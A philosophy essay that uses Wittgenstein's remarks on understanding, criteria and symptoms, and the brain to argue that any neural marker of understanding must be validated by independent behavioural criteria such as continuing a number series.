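# Why a neural marker of understanding needs independent criteria of understanding

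## Correlates, criteria and symptoms

A neural marker of understanding is a measurable brain state that researchers use as evidence that someone understands something. Suppose researchers scan the brains of a hundred students while teaching them the rule behind the series 2, 6, 12, 20, in which each gap is two larger than the one before. They count a student as having grasped the rule once she can continue the series and state the rule. Every student who does both shows the same pattern of brain activity as she does so, and no other student shows it. One researcher then proposes that this pattern is the grasping of the rule.

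Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951), an Austrian-born philosopher who taught at Cambridge, distrusted that last step. His *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953, is a book of short numbered remarks on meaning, understanding and the mind. In §153 he asks why something should be the understanding just because it happened in every case of understanding.

The team would probably find the pattern using electroencephalography (EEG) or functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). EEG uses electrodes on the scalp to record the small voltage changes that large numbers of nerve cells produce when they are active together. fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby nerve cells by a few seconds. Either way, the team starts with voltages or blood oxygen, and someone has to compare the recordings with what the students could do before anyone can call the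 pattern "grasping".

The proposal is that the pattern is the grasping, which is a stronger claim than that the two occur together. The claims differ about a student who continues the series without showing the pattern. If the two merely occur together, she is an exception to a regularity, but if they are identical, she has not grasped the rule. Identity also implies that a student who shows the pattern but cannot continue the series has grasped it. Nobody in the imagined experiment is like either student, so the hundred scans fit both claims equally well. *Neural Correlates of Consciousness Meet the Theory of Identity*, which defends the identity claim about conscious states, grants that regular correlations between mind and brain can support different accounts of how the two are related.

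### Four relations

Two things correlate when they regularly occur together, as when two church clocks strike noon at the same moment every day though neither moves the other. In the strict sense, a correlate occurs when and only when the other thing does. Neuroscientists often use a weaker sense. Miller (2014), in *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness*, cites a widely used definition by the philosopher David Chalmers, which says that a neural correlate is a minimal neural system whose states suffice, under certain conditions, for the corresponding states of consciousness. Under this definition, the conscious state could occur without the neural one. This report uses the strict sense because it gives the scanner proposal its best case.

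Causation is one thing bringing about another, as the moon brings about the tides. The example comes from Place (1956), *Is consciousness a brain process?*, a founding paper of the view that conscious experiences are brain processes. Place pointed out that tidal levels vary with the phases of the moon, but nobody treats a record of one as a record of the other.

Constitution is the relation between a thing and what it consists of; wool, for example, constitutes a jumper. Philosophers usually distinguish constitution from identity because the wool still exists after the jumper is unravelled.

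In an identity, two descriptions apply to one thing. Place's example was lightning, which is a motion of electric charges. He argued that the scientific account must explain the ordinary observations, since correlation alone does not establish an identity. A discharge through the air explains why people report seeing a flash. By that standard, the scanner team would need a theory that started from the pattern and explained why the student says "now I've got it" and writes 30, which even a hundred matching scans would not provide. Place also made his proposal for sensations and mental images, and thought statements about cognition could be analysed into statements about behaviour. In *Sensations and Brain Processes*, another early defence of the identity view, Smart said he resisted assuming a separate psychical item mainly because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should not assume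 more things than one needs. Further scans would not strengthen that reason.

Even someone who is sure that understanding is a brain process could identify the wrong process. Miller argues that some neural correlates of a conscious state are preconditions or consequences of it, not part of what constitutes it. The scanner pattern might likewise reflect a burst of attention just before the student sees the rule, or her relief just after.

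Miller shows that switching off the correlates one at a time does not establish which of them are constituents of the conscious state. The state may disappear because the missing activity was a necessary support but not a constituent, or survive because a missing constituent had a backup. He compares the procedure to Jenga, in which players pull blocks from a tower until it falls. A player learns which blocks the tower cannot lose at that point, but these may not be the same blocks that make up what she was looking for. Miller does think that combining inhibition with stimulation could identify some, but not all, constituents of a conscious state.

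### Angina and the bacillus

None of these relations explains what justified the team in sorting the students in the first place. That requires the distinction between criteria and symptoms that Wittgenstein drew in the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to his Cambridge pupils in 1933–34. Either can be given in answer to the question "How do you know that so-and-so is the case?" His example is angina, in the older sense of a throat infection. Suppose medical science calls angina an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. A doctor who says "I found the bacillus in his blood" gives the defining criterion, and the claim that a man with the bacillus has angina is a loose statement of the definition. A doctor who says "his throat is inflamed" gives a symptom, something that experience has shown to coincide with the criterion. The claim that a man has angina whenever his throat is inflamed is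 therefore a hypothesis, which the next patient may refute.

In the same pages, Wittgenstein applies the distinction to a mental phenomenon, toothache. A child learns the phrase "he has toothache" from people who point out certain behaviour, such as holding one's cheek. Suppose someone later notices that a red patch appears on the cheek whenever people behave this way. If asked how he knows that a person with a red patch has toothache, he can cite the past coincidence. If asked how he knows that a person who holds his cheek has toothache, he can at first say that he holds his own cheek when his tooth hurts. If then asked why that should apply to anyone else, he has no answer, and at this point, Wittgenstein writes, "we have come down to conventions".

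A brain scan looks at first like the red patch. Wittgenstein imagined a man who watches his own brain in a mirror while he thinks, and said that the man observes "a correlation of two phenomena". He allowed people to say that thought takes place in the head, provided they explained what experience would justify saying it. A defender of mind-brain identity can reply with Place's example of lightning, where two kinds of observation turn out to concern one event. Wittgenstein had already warned against saying that the man sees one thing from the inside and from the outside, because he thought this does not remove the difficulty. The mirror example alone cannot settle the dispute, since both sides agree about what the man sees.

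The angina example also counts less against the scanner team than it may appear to. Its criterion is the bacillus, which takes a laboratory to find, while its symptom is visible to anyone who looks down the patient's throat. So the distinction itself doesn't make behaviour the criterion and brain activity the symptom. The team could say that their pattern is the criterion of understanding, just as the bacillus is the criterion of angina.

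Wittgenstein's next paragraph makes this reply even more tempting. He admits that in practice most people could say which phenomenon is the criterion and which the symptom only by making an arbitrary decision on the spot. Doctors use the names of diseases without ever deciding, which he does not think need be a fault. He adds that people are easily persuaded to define a word by what used to be a symptom. Death is an example. Hertzberg (2022) notes in *Wittgenstein on Criteria and Practices* that the criterion of death was once that the heart had stopped, and that in some countries the legal criterion is now that the brain has stopped functioning.

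Something similar could happen to understanding, but the *Blue Book* warns against misreading such a change. Scientists might find it practical to speak of "unconscious toothache" when a tooth is decaying but does not hurt. Wittgenstein sees nothing wrong with this, since anyone can translate the new phrase back into the old ones. The danger is that people take the new phrase for a stupendous discovery, that there are aches nobody feels. If a laboratory announced "unconscious understanding" in students who showed the pattern but could do nothing with the series, it would have to say whether it had discovered something or introduced a new way of talking.

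### What a criterion is

Philosophers have disagreed for seventy years about what Wittgenstein meant by "criterion". The angina passage suggests a logically sufficient condition, since anyone who has the bacillus has angina by definition, and no further fact could show otherwise. This reading fits a disease with a stipulated definition, but it doesn't fit toothache, because people can hold their cheeks and pretend, or understanding, because a student can copy the next number in a series from her neighbour.

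Many interpreters therefore weakened the link. Koethe (1977), in *The Role of Criteria in Wittgenstein's Later Philosophy*, summarises the readings then current as holding that it is true, necessarily or by convention, that a person who behaves in a certain way "is", or else "very likely is", in a certain mental state. Koethe rejected both versions, arguing that few if any mental states would then have criteria. He proposed instead that criteria fix the reference of mental words. If the behaviour only picks out which state a word names, it may leave open what that state is, which perhaps makes this reading the most compatible with neuroscience.

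The weaker link makes criteria defeasible: further information can overturn a judgement that rests on them. In *Second Thoughts about Criteria*, Wright (1984) set out the orthodox view of criteria and questioned whether it is coherent. On this view, a claim typically has several criteria, all of them public. They are necessarily good evidence for the claim and so fix its content. Recognising them can give knowledge that withstands sceptical challenge, yet more information may always show that the claim was unjustified. This last feature troubled Wright because knowledge requires truth. If the criteria can hold while the claim is false, seeing that they hold cannot amount to knowing that the claim is true.

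It is also not obvious why a convention should make anything good evidence. Suppose people agreed to treat snowdrops that are out before February as grounds for predicting a dry March. Wright remarks that such a convention would hardly differ from a superstition. Someone who defends it by pointing out that snowdrops and dry Marches are in fact correlated is now treating the snowdrops as what Wittgenstein calls a symptom, rather than a criterion. Wright had also become much less confident that this notion of a criterion was Wittgenstein's at all.

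Hertzberg goes further and argues that the *Blue Book* passage misdirected the whole debate. By his count, the word "criterion" occurs in 41 remarks of the *Investigations*, and in 21 of them it is part of a question inviting the reader to consider what would count. Wittgenstein sometimes suggests that nothing would, and sometimes that it varies with the context. On this looser reading, criteria are roughly the answers people would give to "When do we say that...?" or "What do you mean by calling it...?" within some practice. In football, the criterion of a goal is that the ball crosses the line while in play. Someone outside the stadium can tell from the roar that the home side has scored, even though the roar is not what people mean by a goal.

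Hertzberg's reading of Wittgenstein looks the most faithful of these, but the defeasible notion is more useful for judging markers. From here on, "criterion" means something that counts as a ground for applying a word because of what the word means, though further facts may defeat it. This fits what teachers do. A student who writes 30, 42, 56 has given her teacher a ground for saying that she understands, and he needs no survey to show that such answers correlate with understanding. If he then finds the answers written on her sleeve, he no longer has that ground.

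Wright's point about knowledge does little harm to this use of the notion, because a laboratory validating a marker needs good grounds for sorting its students but doesn't need to answer a sceptic. The snowdrop example is harder to answer. The best reply is probably that anyone can use a rain gauge to check whether March was dry and test the snowdrops against the result, whereas people would trust a gauge of understanding only after trying it on people they already had grounds to call competent. A defender of identity may object that this describes only the order in which people find things out. That objection is fair, and whether it succeeds depends largely on exactly what Wittgenstein's question is supposed to establish.

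The argument might establish any of three things. The weakest is that a marker must be validated by something other than itself. The team had to know which students had grasped the rule before they could identify any neural pattern as a marker of grasping it. Someone who believes that understanding is a brain process can accept this. Water is H2O, but chemists had to be able to recognise water before they could learn that.

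A stronger claim is that the word "understanding" does not mean a brain process, since people used the word and taught it to their children long before anyone knew what the brain did. This still does not refute the scanner proposal. Place thought it manifestly false that statements about consciousness are statements about brain processes, but he defended the claim that consciousness is a brain process as a reasonable scientific hypothesis.

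The strongest claim is that understanding is not a process, in the brain or anywhere else. It might be closer to an ability, which a student keeps while she is asleep or thinking about something else. If this claim is right, the team's proposal is wrong however well the scans match. But the claim needs its own argument, because it does not follow from the laboratory's dependence on a pencil-and-paper test or from the history of the word "understanding".

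## Wittgenstein's argument step by step

The question in §153 comes from an example in *Philosophical Investigations* (Wittgenstein, 1953). A writes down a series of numbers while B watches and tries to find the law behind it. When A has written 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, B says he can go on. He could not a moment earlier, so his understanding seems to have appeared all at once, and in §151 Wittgenstein tries to identify what appeared.

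B may have been trying out formulas. After A wrote 19, he tried aₙ = n² + n − 1, where n is a number's place in the series, and the next number bore him out. The formula gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 in the first place and 4 + 2 − 1 = 5 in the second, then 9 + 3 − 1 = 11, 16 + 4 − 1 = 19 and 25 + 5 − 1 = 29. The sixth number should therefore be 36 + 6 − 1 = 41. (Each number is one less than its counterpart in the series 2, 6, 12, 20, which the students in the scanner had to continue.)

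But B may not have thought of a formula. Perhaps he watched with a feeling of tension and some vague thoughts, then asked himself what the differences were and found 4, 6, 8, 10. The next difference is 12, which also gives 41. Perhaps he recognised the series and continued it as easily as he would have continued 1, 3, 5, 7, 9. Or he said nothing and wrote the next number, with at most a sensation of "that's easy", which Wittgenstein likens to the quick, light breath of someone slightly startled.

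In §152 Wittgenstein asks whether any of these processes is the understanding. The formula is the most promising candidate, but it could occur to B without his understanding the series. If he remembers it from a textbook but takes the small raised 2 as an instruction to double, he will expect 2, 5, 8, 11 and put 17 in the sixth place. Schroeder (2018), in *Wittgenstein and His Legacy*, makes the same point about teaching. Getting a pupil to learn a rule by heart doesn't guarantee that the pupil will apply it correctly. The teacher can add a second rule for using the first, but the pupil then has to know how to use the second.

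B doesn't need the formula either, since he can get to 41 by looking at the gaps. Feelings are also neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, since people often feel that a puzzle is easy and get it wrong, and others solve it while feeling nothing in particular. In *God, Lions, and Englishwomen* (2018), Schroeder concludes that none of the things that may happen in B seems necessary or sufficient for understanding.

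This is a reason not to identify understanding with anything on the list, but the list contains only things B could have reported, so understanding could still be something he could not have reported. A natural response is that the real process lies behind these "coarser" accompaniments, as Wittgenstein calls them, and that people have not yet looked hard enough for it. Wittgenstein considers this response in §153 and asks three questions about it.

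### Why should a common process be the understanding?

Wittgenstein begins by supposing that he has found something that happened in every case of understanding. He then asks, "why should *it* be the understanding?"

In an invented example, researchers test 80 people on B's series, and 40 can continue it. A process, N, occurs in all 40 of them and in none of the others. This is almost certainly no coincidence. If N had nothing to do with the series and happened to occur in half of the 80, the odds against its occurring in exactly the 40 who can continue the series would be about 10²³ to one. A statistician could still object that a sample of 40 doesn't rule out exceptions, and that N might be missing in as many as 7 per cent of people who understand. Wittgenstein sets this objection aside too, since he supposes that the searcher has found a process that happens in all the cases.

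That leaves four possibilities. Like the pattern in the scanner, N may be a cause of the understanding or one of its effects. It may accompany the understanding because something else, perhaps the last step of working out the gaps, produces both. Or N may be the understanding itself. Wittgenstein wrote a question and not a proof, but the reasoning behind it goes roughly as follows:

1. N occurs in everyone who understands the series and in nobody who does not.
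2. N would occur in exactly those people if it were the understanding. It would also do so if it were the only cause of understanding and never failed to produce it, or if it were an effect or an accompaniment that never occurred without it and was never missing.
3. So the fact that N occurs in exactly those people does not tell us which of the four it is.
4. Anyone who says that N is the understanding needs a reason for preferring that answer to the other three.
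5. Therefore, the fact that N occurs in exactly those people is not a sufficient reason for saying that N is the understanding.

The step from 2 to 3 is the one to challenge. Causes usually fail now and then, and most effects have more than one cause, so perfect agreement is a little surprising if N is a cause, but not if N is the understanding. A defender of identity can therefore say that the figures favour his view, and can add, appealing again to Occam's razor as Smart does, that identity is the simplest account. Both points have some weight. But the agreement favours identity only over an ordinary, fallible cause, and simplicity is a reason for choosing between theories that fit the figures equally well, so neither point makes the figures sufficient by themselves.

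A process can occur in all and only the cases of understanding without being the understanding. Suppose the researchers go back to their recordings and find a different process, M, that also occurs in all 40 of the people who can continue the series and in none of the others. If this correlation were enough to make a process the understanding, N and M would both be the understanding, and would therefore be the same process, which they are not. A defender of identity might reply that N and M together are the understanding. Perhaps they are, but this reply gives up the claim that N by itself is the understanding, even though N correlates with understanding as well as it did before.

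The obvious remedy is to look for new cases in which the four possibilities come apart. Suppose the 81st person writes 41, 55, 71 and explains how the gaps grow, but does not show N. The 82nd shows N clearly, writes 30 after 29 and gives up. What these two people tell the researchers about N depends on how the researchers decide who understands:

| New case | If they judge by what the person can do | If they judge by N |
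|---|---|---|
| Continues and explains the series, without N | She understands, so N is not the understanding | She does not understand, so N may still be the understanding |
| Shows N, but cannot continue | He does not understand, so N is not the understanding | He understands, so N may still be the understanding |

If the researchers judge by N, no case could count against the view that N is the understanding, because they have made N the test of who understands. They would be using the word "understanding" in a new way, like the people in the *Blue Book* who speak of "unconscious toothache". If they want to find out something about understanding, they have to decide whether these two people understand, without using N, before they can use them as evidence about N.

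Experiments that interfere with the brain also need independent criteria of understanding. Suppose researchers suppress N in the 83rd person while she is writing. If she continues correctly, N looks like an effect or accompaniment of her understanding, but this assumes that continuing correctly shows she still understands. If she stops, N may be a cause of her understanding, part of it, or something she needs in order to write. To find out whether she still understands, the researchers would have to ask her to say the next number aloud or pick it from a list, which are further tests of what she can do.

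The same difficulty applies to timing. Suppose N begins three tenths of a second before people say "Now I can go on!" This would make N a cause of the understanding only if the understanding began when they spoke. If it began when N did, N may be the understanding and the words its effect. The researchers need another way to tell when the understanding began before they can use N's timing.

A test on paper is still fallible. The 81st person may have seen the answers, and then her score does not show that she understands. The researchers can find out by giving her a different series, which will give them a better ground of the same kind. Wittgenstein's first question therefore strongly supports the weakest of the three claims, that something other than the marker must validate the marker. It does not rule out that N is the understanding. N remains one of the four possibilities, and premise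 2 would make no sense otherwise.

### How could it have been hidden?

Wittgenstein next asks how the process of understanding can have been hidden from B if B said "Now I understand" *because* he understood. *Understanding* (2013), a blogger's commentary on this part of the book, explains that if understanding is the state of some inner apparatus, B does not know what that state is or whether he is in it. Yet he says without hesitation that he understands.

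This is a serious problem for anyone who expects to find understanding through more careful introspection. The process would have to be close enough to awareness to prompt B's words, yet hidden enough that B notices only the formula and the feeling of ease.

This is a smaller problem for someone who thinks the process is in the brain. Blood that has become too salty can make a woman say she is thirsty, even if she knows nothing about the salt. Similarly, N could make B say "Now I understand" even though B has never heard of N. Someone who identifies understanding with N can also deny that the understanding was hidden from B. On this view, B knew that he understood but did not know that his understanding was N, just as people knew they were seeing lightning long before anyone described it as a motion of electric charges.

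That reply seems good, but whoever gives it accepts that B's right to say "Now I understand" does not rest on any knowledge of N. It is hard to say what it does rest on. Schroeder considers whether B might be reasoning from experience that he will be able to continue now because he always has when a formula came to him like this. Schroeder rejects the idea because B does not reason like this and would not offer such reasoning if challenged. B's past successes may cause his confidence, and they give other people a reason to trust it. According to *Understanding*, Wittgenstein then treats "Now I know" in §§179–184 as a kind of signal and not as a report on an inner state. If so, B did not need to inspect anything before he spoke.

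B can also be wrong. If he says "Now I understand" and then writes 39, A will conclude from the 39 that B only thought he understood. A does not need to know anything about N to correct him.

So A and B both use the word "understand" competently, B about himself and A about B, though neither knows what is going on in B's brain. This supports the claim that the word does not mean a brain process, but it leaves open whether understanding itself is a brain process.

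### How would anyone know what to look for?

Wittgenstein ends §153 by asking how he knows what he has to look for if the process of understanding is hidden. He admits, "I am in a muddle."

Researchers often look for things they cannot yet recognise. Doctors have searched for the unknown cause of a disease by comparing people who had it with people who did not. The searcher could likewise say that she is looking for whatever occurs in people who understand the series and in nobody else. She can use that description only if she can already tell who understands. It may also fit too many things. N and M both fit it, and so might a widening of the pupils or a slight movement of the hand towards the pencil.

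She could look instead for whatever enables people to write 41. This is a better description because it excludes the pupils and probably the hand. But she would then be choosing between N and M by what each contributes to getting the right answer, which requires her to say what the right answer is. Her choice therefore depends on a prior judgement about understanding as much as the original sorting did.

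Wittgenstein says that trying to get hold of the hidden process doesn't even amount to a real attempt. This is fair to someone who looks into his own mind for a process he can't describe, but too harsh on laboratory researchers. They can search using a description taken from elsewhere, as long as they remember where it came from.

### Looking into the reader's brain

Wittgenstein speaks only of a mental process in §153 and turns to the brain a few remarks later, so a neuroscientist might think that his questions in §153 concern introspection and are irrelevant to her work. He gets to the brain through the simpler activity of "reading", which he defines as turning print into speech, dictation into writing or a score into music, whether or not the reader understands any of it.

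In §156 Wittgenstein compares a practised reader with a beginner who spells out some words, guesses others and knows part of the passage by heart. The teacher says that the beginner is only pretending to read certain words. Yet when the beginner says one of those words, the same thing may be going through his mind as through the practised reader's. In that case, people want to say that the difference must lie in the unconscious mind or in the brain, where two different mechanisms are at work. Wittgenstein replies that these mechanisms are only hypotheses to explain and sum up what people observe, which is that one person can read and the other can't yet.

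In the next remark, Wittgenstein imagines people, or other creatures, being trained as "reading-machines". Early in the training, a pupil sees a written word and happens to make roughly the right sound. A bystander says that he is reading, but the teacher says that it was an accident. The pupil goes on to get further words right, and after a while the teacher says, "Now he can read!" Wittgenstein thinks it makes no sense to ask whether the pupil was already reading that first word, unless someone supplies a definition, for instance that the first word a person reads is the first in his first run of fifty correct words. The question does have an answer for a real machine, something like a pianola that turns marks into sounds, because the machine began to read when someone had connected certain parts by wires. But when the teacher said that the pupil could read, he was talking about how the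 pupil reacted to written signs, not about any such connections.

In §158 an objector says that this is only because we know too little about the brain. If we knew more, we could see which connections the training had set up, look into the pupil's brain and say "Now he has read this word". Wittgenstein asks whether it must be like that, or is only probably like that, and if so how probable it is. He then asks what the objector actually knows about these things. Wittgenstein says that if the objector is certain before seeing any evidence, he has only found a form of explanation that convinces him. Moyal-Sharrock (2013), in *Wittgenstein's Razor*, quotes a similar complaint from the *Brown Book*, which Wittgenstein dictated in the mid-1930s. He says there that people are sure that a peculiar state of the brain must correspond to the ability to add or to recite a poem, although they know next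 to nothing about such correspondences.

Asking what anyone knows about the brain made more sense in 1945 than it does now, so suppose the objector's discovery has been made: a connection in the brain, R, exists in all 40 pupils who have learned to read and in none of the 40 who have not. In one pupil, the researchers watch R form as he says the 31st word of his training, but he doesn't start getting words reliably right until about the 60th. The question is whether he read the 31st word.

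If the researchers say yes, they need a reason. They called R the reading connection because they found it in pupils who read reliably, but this pupil was not reading reliably at the 31st word. They could decide to count every word after R forms as one the pupil reads. That might be useful, but it would be a definition, like the one about fifty words. The reasoning about N did not depend on N's being mental, so it also applies to R. R might be a cause of reading that takes another thirty words to have its effect, one of several things a reader needs, or reading itself. The researchers can decide between these only by looking at what pupils do with written words.

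The example in §157 supports a claim about meaning. Wittgenstein says there that the concept of reading was "quite independent" of the concept of a mechanism, and the teacher's case supports this, since he uses the word correctly and knows nothing about mechanisms. The example does not support the stronger conclusion that reading is not R. Some readers may argue that if reading were R, there would have to be a first word that the pupil read, namely the one at which R formed, and there is no such word. But baldness is a matter of hair even though there is no single hair whose loss makes a man bald. R may also form gradually over hundreds of words, in which case the neuroscientist would not expect to find a first word either.

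*Understanding* calls §158 enigmatic and troubling because Wittgenstein seems close to saying that the belief in universal causation is a superstition. It also offers a milder reading, in which he asks only what evidence people have that everything must come down to a mechanism. This reading fits the text well enough, since Wittgenstein attacks the word "must" and never denies that the connection exists. But he went further two years after he wrote the preface to the *Investigations*.

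### Doubting that there is a correlate

In late autumn 1947 Wittgenstein dictated some remarks on thought and the brain. He later cut them out of the typescript and kept them in a box, and his editors published them after his death in the collection *Zettel*. Klagge quotes them at length in *Wittgenstein on Non-Mediative Causality* and warns against hoping that they were just a passing thought, since Wittgenstein took the trouble to save them.

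In §608 Wittgenstein says he finds no supposition more natural than that thinking has no corresponding process in the brain, so that nobody could read thoughts off from brain processes. He assumes that impulses go out from his brain when he talks or writes, but asks why this order should continue further towards the centre rather than arise out of chaos. He imagines seeds that always produce plants of the same kind as their parent, although nothing in the seed corresponds to the plant. One could tell what would grow from such a seed only by knowing its history. In §609 he concludes that physiologists may be unable to investigate certain psychological phenomena, because nothing physiological corresponds to them. In §610 he recognises a man he saw years ago, and asks why anything must have been stored in his nervous system in the meantime. He says that if this upsets our concepts of causality,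 it is high time they were upset.

In §153 Wittgenstein granted that some process is common to all cases of understanding, but in *Zettel* he suggests that there may be none. In the invented example, the 40 people who can continue the series might have nothing in common in their brains that the other 40 lack. Premise 1 would then be false, and there would be no N to argue about. The two objections are independent. Nobody has a reason to ask the question in §153 until someone finds a perfect correlate of understanding. Such a discovery would show that the doubt in *Zettel* was wrong about understanding, but the question in §153 would be as hard to answer as before.

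It is unclear how much Wittgenstein meant to deny. Hacker (2023), in *Wittgenstein on Psycho-Physical Parallelism*, calls the remarks highly controversial and says they have led to several conflicting interpretations. *The 'Prejudice in favour of Psychophysical Parallelism'* (1973), a Royal Institute of Philosophy lecture, reads §§605–611 as rejecting the view that thinking is any sort of process in the head, whether physiological or the work of "a nebulous mental entity". On this reading, both ideas come from the mistaken assumption that some process must mediate between, say, an event and a person's remembering it later.

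Moyal-Sharrock reads Wittgenstein as making a milder claim. She points out that he accepts the impulses going out from the brain, and argues that he never denied that thought depends on physiology. In her view, he denied that anything in the brain matches a particular thought closely enough for someone to read the thought off. A certain kind of impulse might go with thinking as opposed to feeling pain, but not with one thought as opposed to another. She quotes a remark from his lectures that even if hearing "God Save the King" changed part of the brain, and destroying that part made people forget the occasion, there would be no reason to think that the changed structure represented "God Save the King" better than "Rule, Britannia".

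Her reading makes good sense of what he says about impulses in §608, but it fits §609 less well. There he says that nothing physiological may correspond to certain phenomena, which is a stronger claim than that nothing encodes them. On her reading, a neural marker could show that B had grasped some rule, though not which one, whereas on the stronger reading there might be no marker at all.

Wittgenstein's comparison with seeds is dated, because biologists can now tell from a seed's DNA what kind of plant it will become, without knowing where the seed came from. He claimed only that one could imagine seeds without such a structure, and the example still illustrates that a regularity between two things doesn't guarantee a matching structure between them. But it gives no reason to expect that brains are like the imagined seeds. *Zettel* §§608–610 are best treated as a conjecture about what physiologists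 will find, and the argument of §153 doesn't depend on that conjecture being correct.

### From the questions to "not a mental process"

In §154 Wittgenstein answers an objector who thinks the hidden process must still exist. The objector says that if "Now I understand" does not mean "The formula has occurred to me", something more must be going on behind or beside the formula. Wittgenstein agrees that more is needed, but says it consists of the circumstances that justify B in saying he can go on when the formula occurs to him.

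Suppose the formula n² + n − 1 comes into two people's minds as they look at the series. One of them has done algebra for years and has often continued series like this. The other saw the formula on a poster that morning and has never learned what the letter n is for. Only the first is justified in saying "Now I can go on!", although the same formula came into both their minds. In §155 Wittgenstein says that any special experience B may have had would not justify the claim by itself either. Schroeder gives the example of a man who says "Let's play chess" without running through the rules as he speaks. He means the game with those rules because "chess" is its English name, clubs and books have laid the rules down, and he learned to play it at home or at school.

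This explains well why people are entitled to say what they say. An opponent may still answer that the first person's years of algebra matter because of their effect on her brain, and that her schooling is only evidence of the resulting state. Nothing in §§154–155 refutes this answer. Like the second question of §153, these remarks support the claim about what the word means.

Wittgenstein then allows that certain processes, some of them mental, are characteristic of understanding, but concludes that in the sense in which these are processes, "understanding is not a mental process". These processes include trying formulas, looking for differences and feeling that the series is easy. If he means only that understanding is not another process of this kind, he has already given good grounds for the claim in §§151–152.

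In §153, Wittgenstein shows that a process does not count as the understanding merely because it always occurs when someone understands. The process may still be the understanding, so §153 does not establish the stronger claim that many readers attribute to him, that understanding is not a process of any kind. To rule out every process, including those that nobody has discovered, he needs a premise that all processes have some feature that understanding lacks.

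Schroeder offers one such premise about meaning. He quotes Wittgenstein's remark that "no process could have the consequences of meaning something", and adds that any process one thinks of can occur without the person meaning the thing in question. If the same holds for understanding, N could occur in someone who did not understand. But a defender of identity denies this, and will ask how anyone established it.

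Wittgenstein has a better premise, though he only hints at it in §154. His examples of mental processes there are a pain getting stronger or weaker and hearing a tune or a sentence, all of which take time and can stop and start. In a note beside §151 he compares the question "When did your pains get less?" with "When did you stop understanding that word?", and the second is a very odd question. B presumably still understands the series while he eats his lunch, so in this respect his understanding is more like an ability than like a pain or a tune. This argument does not depend on N. But it has to allow for the moment when B could suddenly go on, which was the original reason for looking for a process.

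## What counts as understanding something

A teacher who wants to know whether B understands the series 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 can ask him to continue it and see whether he writes 41, 55, 71. She can ask him to explain it, and he may say that each gap is two larger than the one before. She can write 40 after 29 herself and see whether he objects. If she is teaching him an order instead, she can give it and watch what he does. In §6 of the *Investigations*, a builder's assistant learns to bring a slab when the builder calls "Slab!", and Wittgenstein asks whether someone who acts on the call this way doesn't understand it.

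The main criteria of understanding are correct use, explanation, recognition of mistakes and fitting response. People often satisfy some of them without the others. Most English speakers use "although" correctly every day but would struggle to explain it. Having the right mental image is not one of the criteria. Schroeder points out that the word "winter" may make someone picture an old aunt pouring tea, even though he knows what winter is. Two people may also have the same image but understand the word differently, and the difference shows in how they use and explain it.

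Recognizing mistakes is on the list because people who understand a series still make slips. Suppose two pupils both write 40 after 29. When the teacher asks them to check, one says the gap should have been 12 and changes the number to 41. The other says 40 seems about right. Only the first pupil understands the series, although both originally wrote the same number.

### How many correct steps are enough?

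In §143 Wittgenstein describes a pupil learning to write the natural numbers. The teacher writes out 0 to 9 for him to copy, and may guide his hand at first, but the pupil will come to understand only if he starts writing the numbers on his own. If he writes them in random order, the lesson stops there. But he might swap the numbers in each pair, writing 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, and Wittgenstein says we would almost be tempted to say that he has understood wrongly. The teacher might cure him of the habit, or accept his way of writing the numbers and teach the usual way as a variant of it. Wittgenstein adds that there is no sharp line between random and systematic mistakes.

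Suppose the pupil now regularly gets 0 to 9 right. The teacher shows him how the same digits recur in the units and then in the tens, and at some point he goes on by himself. In §145 Wittgenstein asks how far the pupil has to get before anyone has the right to say that he has mastered the system, and answers that nobody can state a limit.

Even a limit would not exclude every misunderstanding. B's first five numbers fit the formula n² + n − 1, but they also fit n² + n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5), because one of the brackets is zero in each of the first five places. In the sixth place the brackets multiply to 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, so the longer formula gives 161 instead of 41. If B writes 41, the teacher can rule out the longer formula, but adding the bracket (n − 6) to it gives a formula that fits all six numbers and goes wrong at the seventh.

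Correct steps are a ground for saying that B understands the series, even though no particular number of them proves it. A teacher learns more by giving B a new series, or by asking B to explain this one, than by checking another fifty numbers. Similarly, a driving examiner may pass a learner after forty minutes on the road, although no number of minutes guarantees that she can drive. He learns more by taking her round a roundabout and up a hill than by spending another hour on the same straight road.

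In §146 an objector says that continuing the series is only *applying* one's understanding, and that the understanding itself is a state from which the correct use comes. The scanner team would say the same. Wittgenstein suspects that the objector is thinking of how a formula produces a series, and reminds him that people can apply a formula in more than one way. He concludes that the application is "still a criterion of understanding". Something in B may produce the right numbers, but on this view it has not replaced them as a ground for saying that B understands.

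### "Now I can go on"

The objector has a better point in §147. When B says he understands the rule, he has not found this out by checking how he applied it in the past. He seems to know already, whereas A has to wait and see what B writes.

In §180 Wittgenstein suggests that B's words "Now I know how to go on" can be a "signal", and that we judge whether B used it rightly by what he goes on to do. Suppose two people are carrying a piano downstairs, and one takes the weight of the lower end and calls "Got it!" He calls without inspecting his arms, and his friend takes the call as a signal to let go and open the door, not as a report on the condition of his arms. He called at the right time if the piano stays up after his friend lets go.

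Later performance does not always settle whether the signal was right. In §181, B says he can go on, then hesitates and finds that he can't. Wittgenstein asks whether B was wrong, or could go on when he spoke and has since lost the ability. He answers that we shall say different things in different cases. If the telephone rang just as B picked up his pencil and he forgot what he was going to write, it is natural to say that he could have gone on a moment earlier. If nothing interrupted him and he cannot say what he had in mind, it is natural to say he only thought he could. An exercise in §182 describes a man who says he can lift a weight and then fails. He too may have been right when he spoke, for instance if he has since hurt his back.

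People can acquire abilities suddenly, so the suddenness of "Now I can go on!" is not a reason to look for a process that began at that moment. A man who cannot open a combination lock can open it as soon as someone tells him the number. Hearing the number was an event, but being able to open the lock is not a further event that began then and is still going on. In §184, Wittgenstein gives the example of someone who has been trying to remember a tune. The person says "Now I know it" and sings it, although the whole tune can hardly have gone through his mind in that instant.

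### How long does understanding last?

In §150 Wittgenstein says that the grammar of "knows" is closely related to that of "can", "is able to" and "understands". By "grammar" he means how people use these words, including which questions it makes sense to ask with them. Many of his examples concern time. People say that someone was depressed the whole day or has been in continuous pain since yesterday. They also say "Since yesterday I have understood this word", but it would be odd to add "continuously". In a second note to §149 he asks whether someone knows how to play chess all the time or only while making a move. He finds it strange that, on the second answer, knowing how to play would take so much less time than a game.

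These questions are easy to answer if understanding is an ability, since people keep abilities such as swimming while they are asleep.

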